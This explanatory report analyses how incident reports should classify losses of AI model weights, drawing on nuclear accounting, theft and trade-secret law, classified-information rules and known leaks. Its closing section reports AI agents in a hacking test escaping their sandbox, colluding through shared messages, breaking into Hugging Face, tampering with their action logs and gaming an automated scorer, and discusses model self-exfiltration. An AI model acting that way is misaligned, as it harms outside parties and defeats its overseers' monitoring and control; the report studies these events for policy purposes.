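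Nuclear companies regularly report their stock to their regulator, and IAEA inspectors take independent measurements. The European code, by contrast, describes its register as internal, and mentions outside security reviews chiefly for companies without enough expertise of their own. Companies have a decent reason to keep the register private, since a list of every place that holds the weights would help a thief. But a regulator could send an auditor to inspect it without taking a copy.

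### Why a sample is not enough

An auditor at a nuclear plant does not have to open every container. The IAEA uses a formula for the number to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of finding nothing wrong, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to tamper with to get the amount the inspectors are worried about. Suppose 1,000 containers each hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. A thief who wanted 8 kg would have to empty ten of them, so D is 10. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors have to check 206.

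Now suppose the auditor is looking for unregistered copies of a model on 1,000 servers. One copy is enough to run the model, so D is 1, and the auditor has to check 900 servers for the same 90 percent chance. Sampling therefore saves very little work.

Checking every server may still be practical, because a program can search a server for files of the right size and compare their hashes, whereas an inspector has to visit and measure a drum. The formula therefore supports automating audits more than it supports abandoning them. It also assumes that the auditor has a complete list of servers, but an unregistered copy is quite likely to be on a machine that somebody left off the list.

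The IAEA also estimates how long a thief would need to turn stolen material into parts for a weapon, and uses this to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a theft. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Weights need no conversion, so a thief with enough computers could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on the day of the theft. Even a weekly stocktaking would be too slow to prevent misuse.

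### Access records

Access records can help sooner because the developer's systems create them as people and programs use the weights. Each entry should match a task the developer intended, such as starting a server for customers or running a test. An entry with no matching task is the closest equivalent to an inventory difference, and the developer can investigate it within minutes.

This works best when few people and programs have access. Under the European Commission's code, companies have to authorise each one explicitly and review the list at least every six months. If 20 engineers can read a file, the security team may need only one phone call to explain a strange entry, but it may stop making those calls if 2,000 can.

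Access records also preserve some evidence about intent. In Event B, they could show that the employee ran the normal publishing program and chose the wrong file. That would support her claim that it was a mistake, but would not prove it. In Event A, they might show that an employee's account read the weights while she was on a plane, which would suggest that someone else used her password. Nuclear accounts contain no comparable evidence, because a shortfall in material is not linked to a particular person.

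But an authorised reading of the file can still be part of a theft. If an employee with full permissions copies the weights for a competitor, the record of her access may look the same as those from her ordinary work, and investigators would have to find out why she read the file.

### Counting the data that leaves

A developer can also monitor its network for the extra outbound traffic that sending out a stolen weight file would cause. A theft is harder to detect when the network carries a lot of other traffic.

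A hypothetical developer might send a billion text answers a day at 10 kilobytes each, or 10 terabytes, plus 100 million images and other files at two megabytes each, or 200 terabytes. A weight file the size of Kimi K3's, at 1.56 terabytes, would be less than 1 percent of the daily total of 210 terabytes.

The alarm calculation for plutonium works here too. If the daily total typically varies by 5 percent, the standard deviation is 10.5 terabytes. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold would be about 17 terabytes above the expected total. On a day when somebody sent out the whole weight file, the alarm would go off about 7 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent on a day when nothing happened.

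These figures are illustrative, and real traffic would vary less neatly. A developer that sent only text could detect a loss much more easily, because the weight file would be about 16 percent of its daily traffic. But a popular service that sends images and video has a problem similar to the large plutonium plant's, where the normal error is as big as the loss that matters.

Nuclear accountants deal with this partly by dividing a plant into areas and accounting for the material in each one separately. A developer can do the same with its network. If the servers storing the weights normally send half a terabyte a day outside the company, with a standard deviation of 0.1 terabytes, an extra 1.56 terabytes would be more than 15 standard deviations and would trigger the alarm almost every time. The European Commission's code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave through any interface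 with access to the weights.

The developer can also match outgoing data to customers' requests. If it could explain all but 0.1 percent of its 210 terabytes, the unexplained traffic would normally be about 0.2 terabytes, and the theft would increase that more than eightfold. The amount of traffic the developer can't explain therefore limits detection, and a large developer with good records could detect a theft more easily than a small one with bad records.

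Even a correct alarm has the same weakness as an inventory difference. It shows that a lot of unexplained data left the network, but the data could be weights, a customer's videos, or a misdirected backup. Network monitoring also misses anything that leaves on a portable drive, so the code separately calls for rules on removable media.

### Proving that no other copy exists

If all these records are complete and accurate, the developer can use them to show that a particular copy moved from one server to another on 10 March, that an employee's account started the transfer, and that the file that arrived has the same hash as the one that left. The developer can also show that staff later deleted both copies.

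An inventory of model weights cannot show that no other copy exists. At the plutonium plant, finding the full 102 kg would have been good evidence, within measurement error, that nobody else had any of it. A developer that finds all 13 of its copies has learned nothing about whether someone else has a fourteenth. At most, it can show that making another copy would have left a record, and that it looked for such a record and found none.

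The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer was to notice a theft. The IAEA calculates its chance of detection by combining the probability that inspectors look at the right item with the probability that they recognise the problem. A developer could do the same for the public storage folder (Event C). If it has logs for seven of the nine days, and a reviewer would recognise a download in those logs nine times out of ten, its chance of noticing a download was 7/9 × 0.9, or 70 percent.

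Suppose that before anyone checked the logs, the developer thought there was a 30 percent chance that somebody had downloaded the weights. It checks and finds nothing. The chance is now:

(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11 percent

The first 0.3 is the original estimate, the second is the chance of missing a download, and 0.7 is the chance that there was none. If the logs had covered only two of the nine days, the answer would be about 26 percent, and the developer would have learned very little. The calculation assumes that the gaps in the logs are unrelated to the download. The original 30 percent is also a guess, and a company that would rather not report anything might guess lower. An incident form could avoid the guess by having companies state how much of the exposure their logs cover.

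A more ambitious solution is to tie weights to something that can be counted, as plutonium can. The European Commission's code asks companies to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect keys. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, so the developer could concentrate on counting the chips. An ordinary stocktaking would reveal a missing chip.

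A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which means running the model inside a protected part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for work on AI security. They ranked a specialised, tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Engineers still have to design and build such a module.

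If such modules worked, and if the weights never existed in readable form anywhere else, the inventory difference would be meaningful again. The second condition is harder to meet, because the developer has to train the model before locking it away, and a copy made during training would not be in any module.

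## When is a copy of the weights a theft, a leak or neither?

Criminal law is of limited use to a developer that finds a stray copy of its weights and has to classify the event. Lawmakers wrote most theft offences for things that a thief carries away, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Courts have disagreed about whether such copying is a crime, even when the facts were the same. The rules for classified information are a better guide, because people can copy secrets too.

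### Copying and the law of theft

English judges considered the problem in *Oxford v Moss* (1979). A student had obtained a draft of his upcoming engineering exam. He meant to give the paper back, so the prosecution accused him of stealing the information on it. The judges held that information is not property under the law of theft. The university had a right over property that let it keep the questions confidential, but a student could not steal that right.

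One could object that borrowing an exam paper is much like keeping it, because the paper is worthless once a candidate has read it. This objection is weaker for weights, because a developer can still sell access to a model after someone has copied its weights.

The best-documented American example involves source code. Sergey Aleynikov wrote high-frequency trading software at Goldman Sachs. On his last day in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code to a server in Germany, then deleted his command history. His next employer, a startup, was paying him over $1 million a year to help build its own trading system. A jury convicted him of two federal crimes, and the trial court sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

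The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned both convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The National Stolen Property Act covers stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money", and the judges held that purely intangible code was none of these. Aleynikov had not taken physical control of anything, and Goldman could still use its code. The judges cited an earlier case in which another court had called payment codes for lorry drivers "simply sequences of digits". Model weights are also sequences of digits, so an intruder who downloaded them could argue that the Act doesn't cover them either.

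In *United States v. Aleynikov*, the Second Circuit held that a programmer who uploaded his employer's source code to an outside server had not violated the National Stolen Property Act, because the code was intangible. The court did not decide whether taking a disc or thumb drive containing the code would have violated the Act. In *United States v. Agrawal*, it later upheld the conviction of an employee who had taken his employer's code on printed paper. An intruder who steals a backup drive containing model weights might therefore commit a federal property crime that an intruder who downloads the same weights does not.

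The other charge against Aleynikov came under the Economic Espionage Act, which then applied to trade secrets in products "produced for" or "placed in" commerce. Goldman never intended to sell its trading system, so the charge failed. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the result but found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt such behaviour. Congress changed the wording in December 2012, and under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter the offence now covers secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce, which should include the weights behind a paid API.

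New York prosecuted Aleynikov for the same upload under a state law from 1967. In *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), the New York Court of Appeals upheld his conviction for making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. The court reasoned that even if the code was intangible, the copy took up physical space on the German server's hard drive. Aleynikov argued that he had never meant to deprive Goldman of anything, but the court replied that the law concerned appropriating the *use* of a secret, which the owner and the copier can both have at once.

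This describes well what an intruder gains by copying weights (Event A). But a jury decided in 2010 that Aleynikov's upload was a federal crime, an appeals court decided in 2012 that it wasn't, and in 2018 it counted as a state crime with a different name. An incident form should therefore ask whether somebody deliberately copied the weights without authority, which a developer may be able to answer in the first week, and leave the name of the crime to the courts.

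### Laws that mention copying

Trade-secret laws avoid much of this difficulty because they list copying separately from theft. The U.S. Code lists copying, downloading, uploading and transmitting a secret alongside stealing it. It also lists destroying a secret, so a competitor who deliberately deleted a developer's only copy (Event D) might be guilty too.

Both of its main offences require the person to act knowingly, so neither covers the employee who publishes the weights by mistake (Event B). The ordinary offence carries up to ten years in prison. For that offence, the person must also intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must either intend to injure the owner or know that the act will do so. An activist who published stolen weights on principle could deny intending an economic benefit. If the person intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government,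 the requirements about economic benefit and injury do not apply, and the maximum sentence rises to 15 years.

The United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 contains a similar offence, *Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets*. It covers people who obtain, copy, record, retain or disclose a trade secret, or provide access to it, if they know or ought to know that they have no authority to do so. The conduct must also meet a "foreign power condition". The maximum sentence is 14 years.

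*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) entitles owners of trade secrets to legal remedies. It treats unauthorised copying of electronic files as unlawful acquisition, without mentioning the copier's purpose. An owner could therefore have a claim against a hobbyist who copied the weights out of curiosity, even though an American prosecutor might struggle to convict that person.

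A law can therefore treat copying as wrongful even if the owner still has the original. But these laws exist to punish people or compensate owners after somebody has established the facts. They don't require the developer to tell anyone about a copy.

### Rules for classified information

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* obliges contractors that hold classified American government information to report any "loss, compromise, or suspected compromise" of it. In ordinary security usage, a document is lost if nobody can find it, and compromised if an unauthorised person has seen or obtained it. A spy who photographs a document and puts it back has compromised it without causing a loss.

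Event A is a compromise in this sense, and so is Event B once a stranger has downloaded the file. Event C, in which a folder stays public for nine days and the logs are incomplete, is a suspected compromise, and Event D is at most a loss.

The contractor must start a preliminary inquiry immediately after learning of a security violation. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise, the contractor promptly sends an initial report. After a full investigation, it sends a final report with specific reasons for concluding that a compromise did or did not occur.

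The contractor addresses intent mainly at the final stage. If it can identify the employee responsible, it must state in the final report whether that person deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or showed a pattern of carelessness that was not deliberate. But it must also promptly report any sign of actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI. Under similar rules for weights, a developer could report Event C before it knew whether anyone had taken the file. The categories of blame cover only the developer's own staff, though, so the form would need another field for an unknown downloader's intent.

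At least one rule for classified information considers intent earlier. The *Reports* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies that the NRC supervises to report suspected thefts and deliberate disclosures within one hour. They log other losses and possible compromises, and send the NRC a copy of the log every month. Under this rule, a developer would report Event A within the hour but might not report Events B and C for weeks. This would work poorly for weights, since a public link can do more damage than a private theft. The hour also runs from "the event", so a company that discovered a theft the next day would already be late.

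Individuals also have duties. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the *Loss or possible compromise* rule requires anyone who knows of a possible compromise to tell a security officer immediately, and the *Violations of classified information requirements* rule extends to people who only suspect one. A similar duty inside AI companies would bar the employee in Event B from waiting to see whether anybody noticed.

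The comparison with classified information has limits. Officials decide in advance which information is classified, but no government has sorted models this way. The contractor's final report must also give the full name and social security number of the person mainly responsible, along with any earlier compromises they caused. This may help catch spies, but it would also give employees a strong reason to hide honest mistakes.

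### Exposure without proof of copying

Under these rules, someone still has to decide whether a suspected compromise was real. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles some classified information, requires a preliminary report within 24 hours that assesses the possibility of compromise. Its security officer can then find that no loss or compromise occurred, or that one occurred but could not reasonably be expected to damage national security.

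If the logs for Event C covered only seven of the nine days, neither finding would be accurate, because the developer would not have shown that the weights stayed secret or that anyone had copied them. "Suspected compromise" should therefore be available as a final classification as well as an initial one. Otherwise, to close the case, a developer would have to report either a compromise or no compromise without knowing which was true, and most companies would prefer to report none.

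The requirement to give reasons would still be useful. The developer could say which days its logs covered, what any records of outbound data showed, whether the folder's address was easy to guess, whether search engines had listed it, and whether copies had turned up elsewhere. Another developer or a regulator could then judge how far to trust a finding of "no evidence of copying".

An outside check would be better still. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, defence contractors with security clearances must let Defense Department staff examine their equipment on request after certain cyber incidents. The staff may use this access only to determine whether defence information left the network and, if so, what it was. A similarly limited power would let an AI regulator check the logs for a download without inspecting the rest of the business.

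Trade-secret law gives the developer a reason to say as little as possible. The American definition protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a report that the weights sat in a public folder for nine days could be used as evidence that the developer had not. The British definition is less strict. It covers information that could reasonably be expected to be subject to protective measures, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures", so leaving a folder open by mistake does not in itself end the protection.

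### An accident that other people exploit

Suppose in Event B the employee publishes the weights at 10:00 a.m. At 10:20, a student downloads them from the company's official page, reasonably assuming the company meant to release them. At 11:00, the company removes the file and announces its mistake. At noon, someone who has read the announcement gets a copy from another website and offers it for sale.

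The student is not a thief in any useful sense, but the seller is close to being one. The European Union directive supports this distinction, because acquiring a secret is also unlawful if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it came from someone disclosing it unlawfully. The two downloaders differ in what they knew when they made their copies. By the afternoon, the incident includes a mistake, an innocent download and a deliberate misappropriation. "Accident" describes how it began but would badly mislead someone trying to find the seller. A record with a separate entry for each step, as in the sequences that some VERIS analysts use, could include all three.

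The chain can also run through several companies. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through another company's systems. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Other hackers had taken that information from a third company, the AI training startup Mercor.

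These people were using the model, but there is no public evidence that they obtained its weights. On 23 April, Fortune relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks. A state cybersecurity bulletin, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), later relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access. Anthropic could do this because the model was running on systems where it or its vendor controlled who could log in, but it could not have revoked a copy of the weights.

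Calling this event "a leak of Mythos" would lead many readers to assume that outsiders had obtained the weights. "Unauthorised use of a model" is more accurate. An intruder in a vendor's systems might also find the weights there, but Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment.

### A recipient who passes the file on

Some copies get out through people who were authorized to have them. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

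In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed on X that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The employee presumably shared the file on purpose but may not have meant Mistral any harm.

"Unauthorised access" is the wrong description of a recipient who passes on a file like this. The trial court in Aleynikov's federal case dismissed a third charge, of computer misuse, because Goldman had authorised him to access the code, though not to take it. The European Union directive's wording fits this situation better because it separately covers people who disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or a contractual duty to limit its use.

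A broad definition of theft would include cases in which a recipient was entitled to one copy and made another without permission. But security researchers who count thefts usually seem to have intruders and spies in mind, which explains why RAND's count differs from that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. "Leak" is a reasonable word for these cases, as long as the incident report also states that the disclosure was deliberate. Otherwise readers may confuse them with Event B.

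A developer would also learn different lessons from a leak and a break-in. Stronger network defences would not have stopped the customer's employee. Mistral could have given copies to fewer customers, run the model for them on its own servers, or marked each copy so that it could trace a leak. Mensch said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern. He did not publicly name the customer.

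### Compressed, fine-tuned and distilled copies

The Miqu file was a quantised copy of Mistral's weights, meaning that each number was stored with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters, like Miqu, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but 35 gigabytes at four bits. The compressed model is slightly less accurate but usually almost as capable. Expanding the file to its old size does not restore the lost precision. Quantisation also changes the file's hash, so a search for exact copies would miss the quantised version.

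Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, produces descendants. In 2023, academic researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make a chatbot called Vicuna. Meta's licence did not let them republish its weights, so they first published only the differences:

published number = Vicuna's weight − LLaMA's weight

Vicuna's developers published a file of the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. Anyone who had LLaMA could add the file to it to get Vicuna, but the file was useless alone. Publishing it did not leak LLaMA, though it made the copies of LLaMA already circulating more useful.

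A workable test for a derived copy is whether somebody calculated the new file from the old weights.

| What the holder has | How somebody made it | Loss of exclusive control of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A quantised model | By rounding the original weights | Yes |
| A fine-tuned descendant | By training that started from the original weights | Yes, even if many of the numbers have changed slightly |
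| A merged model | By averaging the weights of two or more models | Usually, but the share from each model matters |
| A file of differences | By subtracting the original weights from a descendant's | Not from this file alone |
| One part of the model, recovered through an API | By calculating it from the model's outputs | No, but part of the secret is out |
| A distilled model | By training another model on the original's outputs | No |

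The test works least well when someone recovers part of the weights through an API, as in RAND's OpenAI example. The researchers never had the file, but they recovered some of its contents. A report should call this a partial loss of secrecy. An incomplete download of a weight file raises a similar problem. The partial file may not run, but the thief might come back for the rest, so it would be sensible to report the download.

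Distillation causes more confusion because it can give a competitor much of what it wanted from the weights. The competitor sends a model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The resulting model has similar abilities but different weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

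That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for a busy customer, so a developer has to connect the accounts to recognise the campaign. Even a proven campaign would not be a theft of weights. It could break the developer's terms of service, and lawyers could argue about trade secrets. But the developer can close the accounts to limit further copying, and whoever trained the new model still needed computers, engineers and a base model of their own. A report that counts distillation and stolen files together would make thefts look far more common than the evidence supports.

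A developer that can examine a suspicious model's weights can often tell whether it is a copy of the developer's own model or was distilled from it. The weights of a fine-tuned copy normally stay numerically close to the original's. A distilled model starts from different weights, so its weights should not match even when its answers do. If the suspicious model is available only through an API, the developer can compare only answers, and similar answers are much weaker evidence that the weights were stolen.

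### Copies that nobody can recall

In Aleynikov's case, one copy of the code quickly became several. He uploaded it to a server on 5 June 2009. The FBI arrested him four weeks later, and he told agents that by then there was code on his home computer, his laptop, a flash drive and an external hard drive. German police removed two drives from the server. He had also put software in his new employer's online account, and an analyst who compared it with Goldman's found only minor modifications.

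Investigators could find these places because the suspect talked to them and they had a backup of the command history he had deleted from his computer. No such list of places exists for weights shared on a public download network, as LLaMA's were.

The developer should list the copies it knows about, who has them, and how it established this, rather than tick a single box for "recovered". If police seize a laptop containing one copy, the developer can mark that copy as recovered and leave the incident open. The British offence of "retaining" a trade secret fits this situation well, because someone who keeps a copy may still be breaking the law long after it was made.

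Regulators need a way to close the response to an incident, or open cases will accumulate. Under the rules for contractors that handle classified information, a contractor can stop accounting for an item but must make a report if the item's location is later discovered. An AI developer could likewise finish its investigation and report again if the weights reappeared.

The danger from lost weights may decline even though the copies remain. LLaMA was an important leak in 2023, but people can now freely download far more capable models. A developer could close a case on the grounds that the lost model now offers little that people can't get legally. That would be a judgement about risk, and the record should still show that the copies exist.

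### The known cases

The clearest break-in happened at NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022 it announced that its code repositories had been breached and that the stolen material included proprietary software and source code. Files that appeared to contain its image models then circulated on download networks. The table compares this case with the others.

| Case | First cause | Later acts | Intent of each actor | What remains unknown |
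|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 (history) | An intruder broke into its repositories | Strangers shared and ran the files | The intruder acted deliberately, for reasons not publicly established. Users knew, or could have known, that the files were stolen | Who broke in, and how many copies exist |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 (history) | Somebody with access apparently passed on the weights | Others posted links, copied the files and built on them | The disclosure looks deliberate. Later users had many different purposes | Who disclosed the weights first, and whether they had approval to hold them |
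| Mistral's "Miqu", 2024 (history) | A customer's employee leaked a quantised model, according to Mistral | Users downloaded and adapted it | Deliberate disclosure, but no known wish to harm Mistral | The employee's reasons, and where all the copies went |
| Distillation campaigns, alleged in 2025 and 2026 | Competitors allegedly collected outputs from closed models | They allegedly trained their own models on the outputs | Deliberate, if the allegations are true | How much the outputs improved the competitors' models |
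| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A group got in through a vendor, using a contractor's access and leaked information | The group used the model until Anthropic revoked the access | The group acted deliberately, reportedly without launching cyberattacks. The contractor's exact part is unclear | Everything the group did with the model. No loss of weights is known |

There are too few historical cases to show how weights are most likely to get out. Leaks posted on public websites are also much easier to notice than thefts by people who keep quiet, so the table probably overstates the share of leakers and hobbyists.

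As of early October 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of one of its closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported the same as of December 2025. NovelAI comes closest to an exception, but its announcement mentioned software and source code, and it was not a frontier developer. Mistral did confirm that restricted weights had leaked, although Mensch described the model as old and said the company had distributed it "quite openly". It is therefore reasonable to say that a frontier company has lost control of unreleased weights, but none has publicly confirmed the theft of a current flagship model.

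Thefts could still have occurred that the developer missed or did not announce. American state laws do not require a report under the weights clause until somebody is hurt, so the lack of public confirmation is only modest evidence that no thefts have occurred.

### Why an open release is not an incident

When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, strangers all over the world obtained the weights, and Moonshot AI could no longer recall them. Event B has the same physical result, and the model might be just as useful to a criminal in either case.

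The difference is authority. Under the British trade-secrets offence, a person's conduct is unauthorised if they are not entitled to decide on it and have no consent from someone who is. Moonshot AI was entitled to publish its own model. The employee in Event B may have been allowed to publish files, but nobody had agreed to publish that one. If a company approves the release of a small model but a faulty script uploads a larger one, the company has consented only to the small model's release, and the larger one is an inadvertent release.

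Regretting an open release doesn't turn it into a leak, and permission given afterwards doesn't change how a leak began. When Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, jokingly suggested that the uploader might consider crediting the company. If Mistral had then licensed the file, later downloads would have been legitimate, but the first upload would still have been an unauthorised disclosure.

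An incident report would be a poor way to deal with open releases, although governments may have good reasons to worry about them and some releases are more dangerous than a theft. A regulator can learn from a theft report what only the developer and the thief knew, but a report on an open release would repeat what the company had already announced. To prevent the release of a dangerous model, a government has to examine the decision before the company publishes the weights.

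## How should a report classify a model that copies its own weights?

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, write files or browse the web. If those commands could reach both the model's own weights and an outside computer, the agent could copy the weights out, which is called self-exfiltration. Developers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should not contain the weights or an open route to the internet, so more than one safeguard would normally have to fail first.

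Suppose an agent copies its model's weights to a server outside the company during an internal test, and nobody told it to (Event E). The developer has lost exclusive control of the weights, as it does when an intruder copies them (Event A), but there is no intruder, and no human intended the weights to leave the company.

"Accident" is not a good description either. The employee who publishes weights by mistake (Event B) only chooses the wrong file. An agent copying its own weights would have to find the file, find somewhere to send it, and carry out a series of steps to transfer it. If the developer had blocked one route, the agent might have tried another. The outside server might also be running the copy, in which case the developer has to stop a program as well as find a file.

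There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a frontier model copying its own weights outside a test. The closest real incident is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and took another company's data without being told to.

### Wording that leaves out the actor

Under SB 1047, a developer could have reported Event E as an "escape" of the weights without deciding whether software can commit theft. The word "exfiltration" in California's current law also fits, because it does not specify who or what removes the weights, but the event would still have to meet that law's injury condition.

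The EU's code of practice sets the same five-day reporting deadline for self-exfiltration as for any other exfiltration of weights. This is sensible, because by the deadline a company may know that the weights were copied out but not whether an intruder or the model started the transfer.

A model that copies its own weights is harder to classify in incident databases. Under the MIT taxonomy, a coder can enter "AI" as the entity, but must then decide whether the outcome was intentional. The developer did not expect it, but the agent may have been working towards it. A VERIS analyst could argue for classifying the incident as hacking, misuse or error.

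### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

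METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages on a shared software service. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

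OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They took passwords and keys, some private data, and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

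There is no public evidence that any model's weights left OpenAI. However, the independent check on this is weak, because METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise or anything after 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If they could have reached weights from there, the incident would also include an exposure, but there is no public evidence that they could.

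OpenAI did try to contain the weights. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family and locked down the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. A developer responding to Event E would also have to search for internal copies, since any of them might behave the same way.

### Did the agents intend it?

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said that the models had none, according to Fortune (2026). An incident form with one box for intent could not distinguish a company's intentions from its software's.

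For the software, it helps to separate purpose, awareness and malice.

There is good evidence that the agents acted with purpose, in that they chose steps they expected to help them pass the test. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said they had sought secret information to help them cheat, but five weeks later METR concluded that they had mainly been looking for clues about the automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so hundreds of agents attacked another company because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

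The evidence of awareness comes mostly from the agents' chains of thought, the text they generate while working through a problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", followed by "Yet goal solution." METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

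That note is weaker evidence of deliberate wrongdoing than it would be if an employee had written it before breaking into a company, because nobody has shown that such text reliably reflects what produces a model's actions. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the transcripts. METR warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that its summaries might be too charitable.

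There is little sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But theft doesn't require an intent to break things, and Hugging Face still had to replace its stolen keys.

A developer can report most of what matters here without deciding whether software has intentions. It can state what task the agent had, what limits its instructions set, whether its reasoning mentioned those limits, and what it did next. In this case, the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents discussed that restriction at length while looking for ways around it. For Event E, a regulator would learn more from those four facts than from a ticked box marked "intentional".

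### Why the deception trigger was hard to apply

In California, New York and Illinois, one category of critical safety incident does not require anyone to be harmed. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

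In July, Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the breach met these conditions. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to cheat, but might equally have been using every available means to solve the task. They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk seemed hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited.

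The August reports strengthened the case for deception but did not settle it. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained altered entries, all of which were small tests. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

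Both organisations found that the tampering targeted the automated scorer, and saw little or no sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. This arguably counts as deceiving the developer, just as tricking an exam-marking machine arguably deceives the school, but a scorer that measures ability is not obviously one of the developer's "controls". One agent also misleadingly described a change it proposed to Hugging Face's code. That deception targeted Hugging Face, and the trigger covers only deception of the developer.

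A regulator assessing catastrophic risk could now quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. A company might choose a milder phrase if it expected this one to create a reporting duty.

The reports on concealment were also slow to appear, coming out 37 days after OpenAI connected the breach to its agents. A developer still investigating whether its agents had deceived it could argue that California's 15-day reporting period had not begun.

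Event E might not meet the trigger. If somebody had forgotten to remove a permission, an agent could copy its weights out in a way the logs recorded, without deceiving anyone. Only the weights clause could then apply, and it has an injury condition.

### Accident, attack or a class of its own

A regulator could treat self-exfiltration in three ways.

| Treatment | Who would hear about it | What investigators would examine | Where it would appear in the statistics |
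|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's accident | The AI regulator, and anyone whose systems the copy reached | The sandbox, permissions, missed alerts and training | With inadvertent releases and configuration errors |
| An attack by an actor | Police, and other companies that might be targets | The route out, any stolen passwords, and where the weights went | With hacking and theft |
| A class of its own | All of these, and other developers with similar models | Both lists, and whether other copies of the model behave in the same way | Separately, as self-exfiltration |

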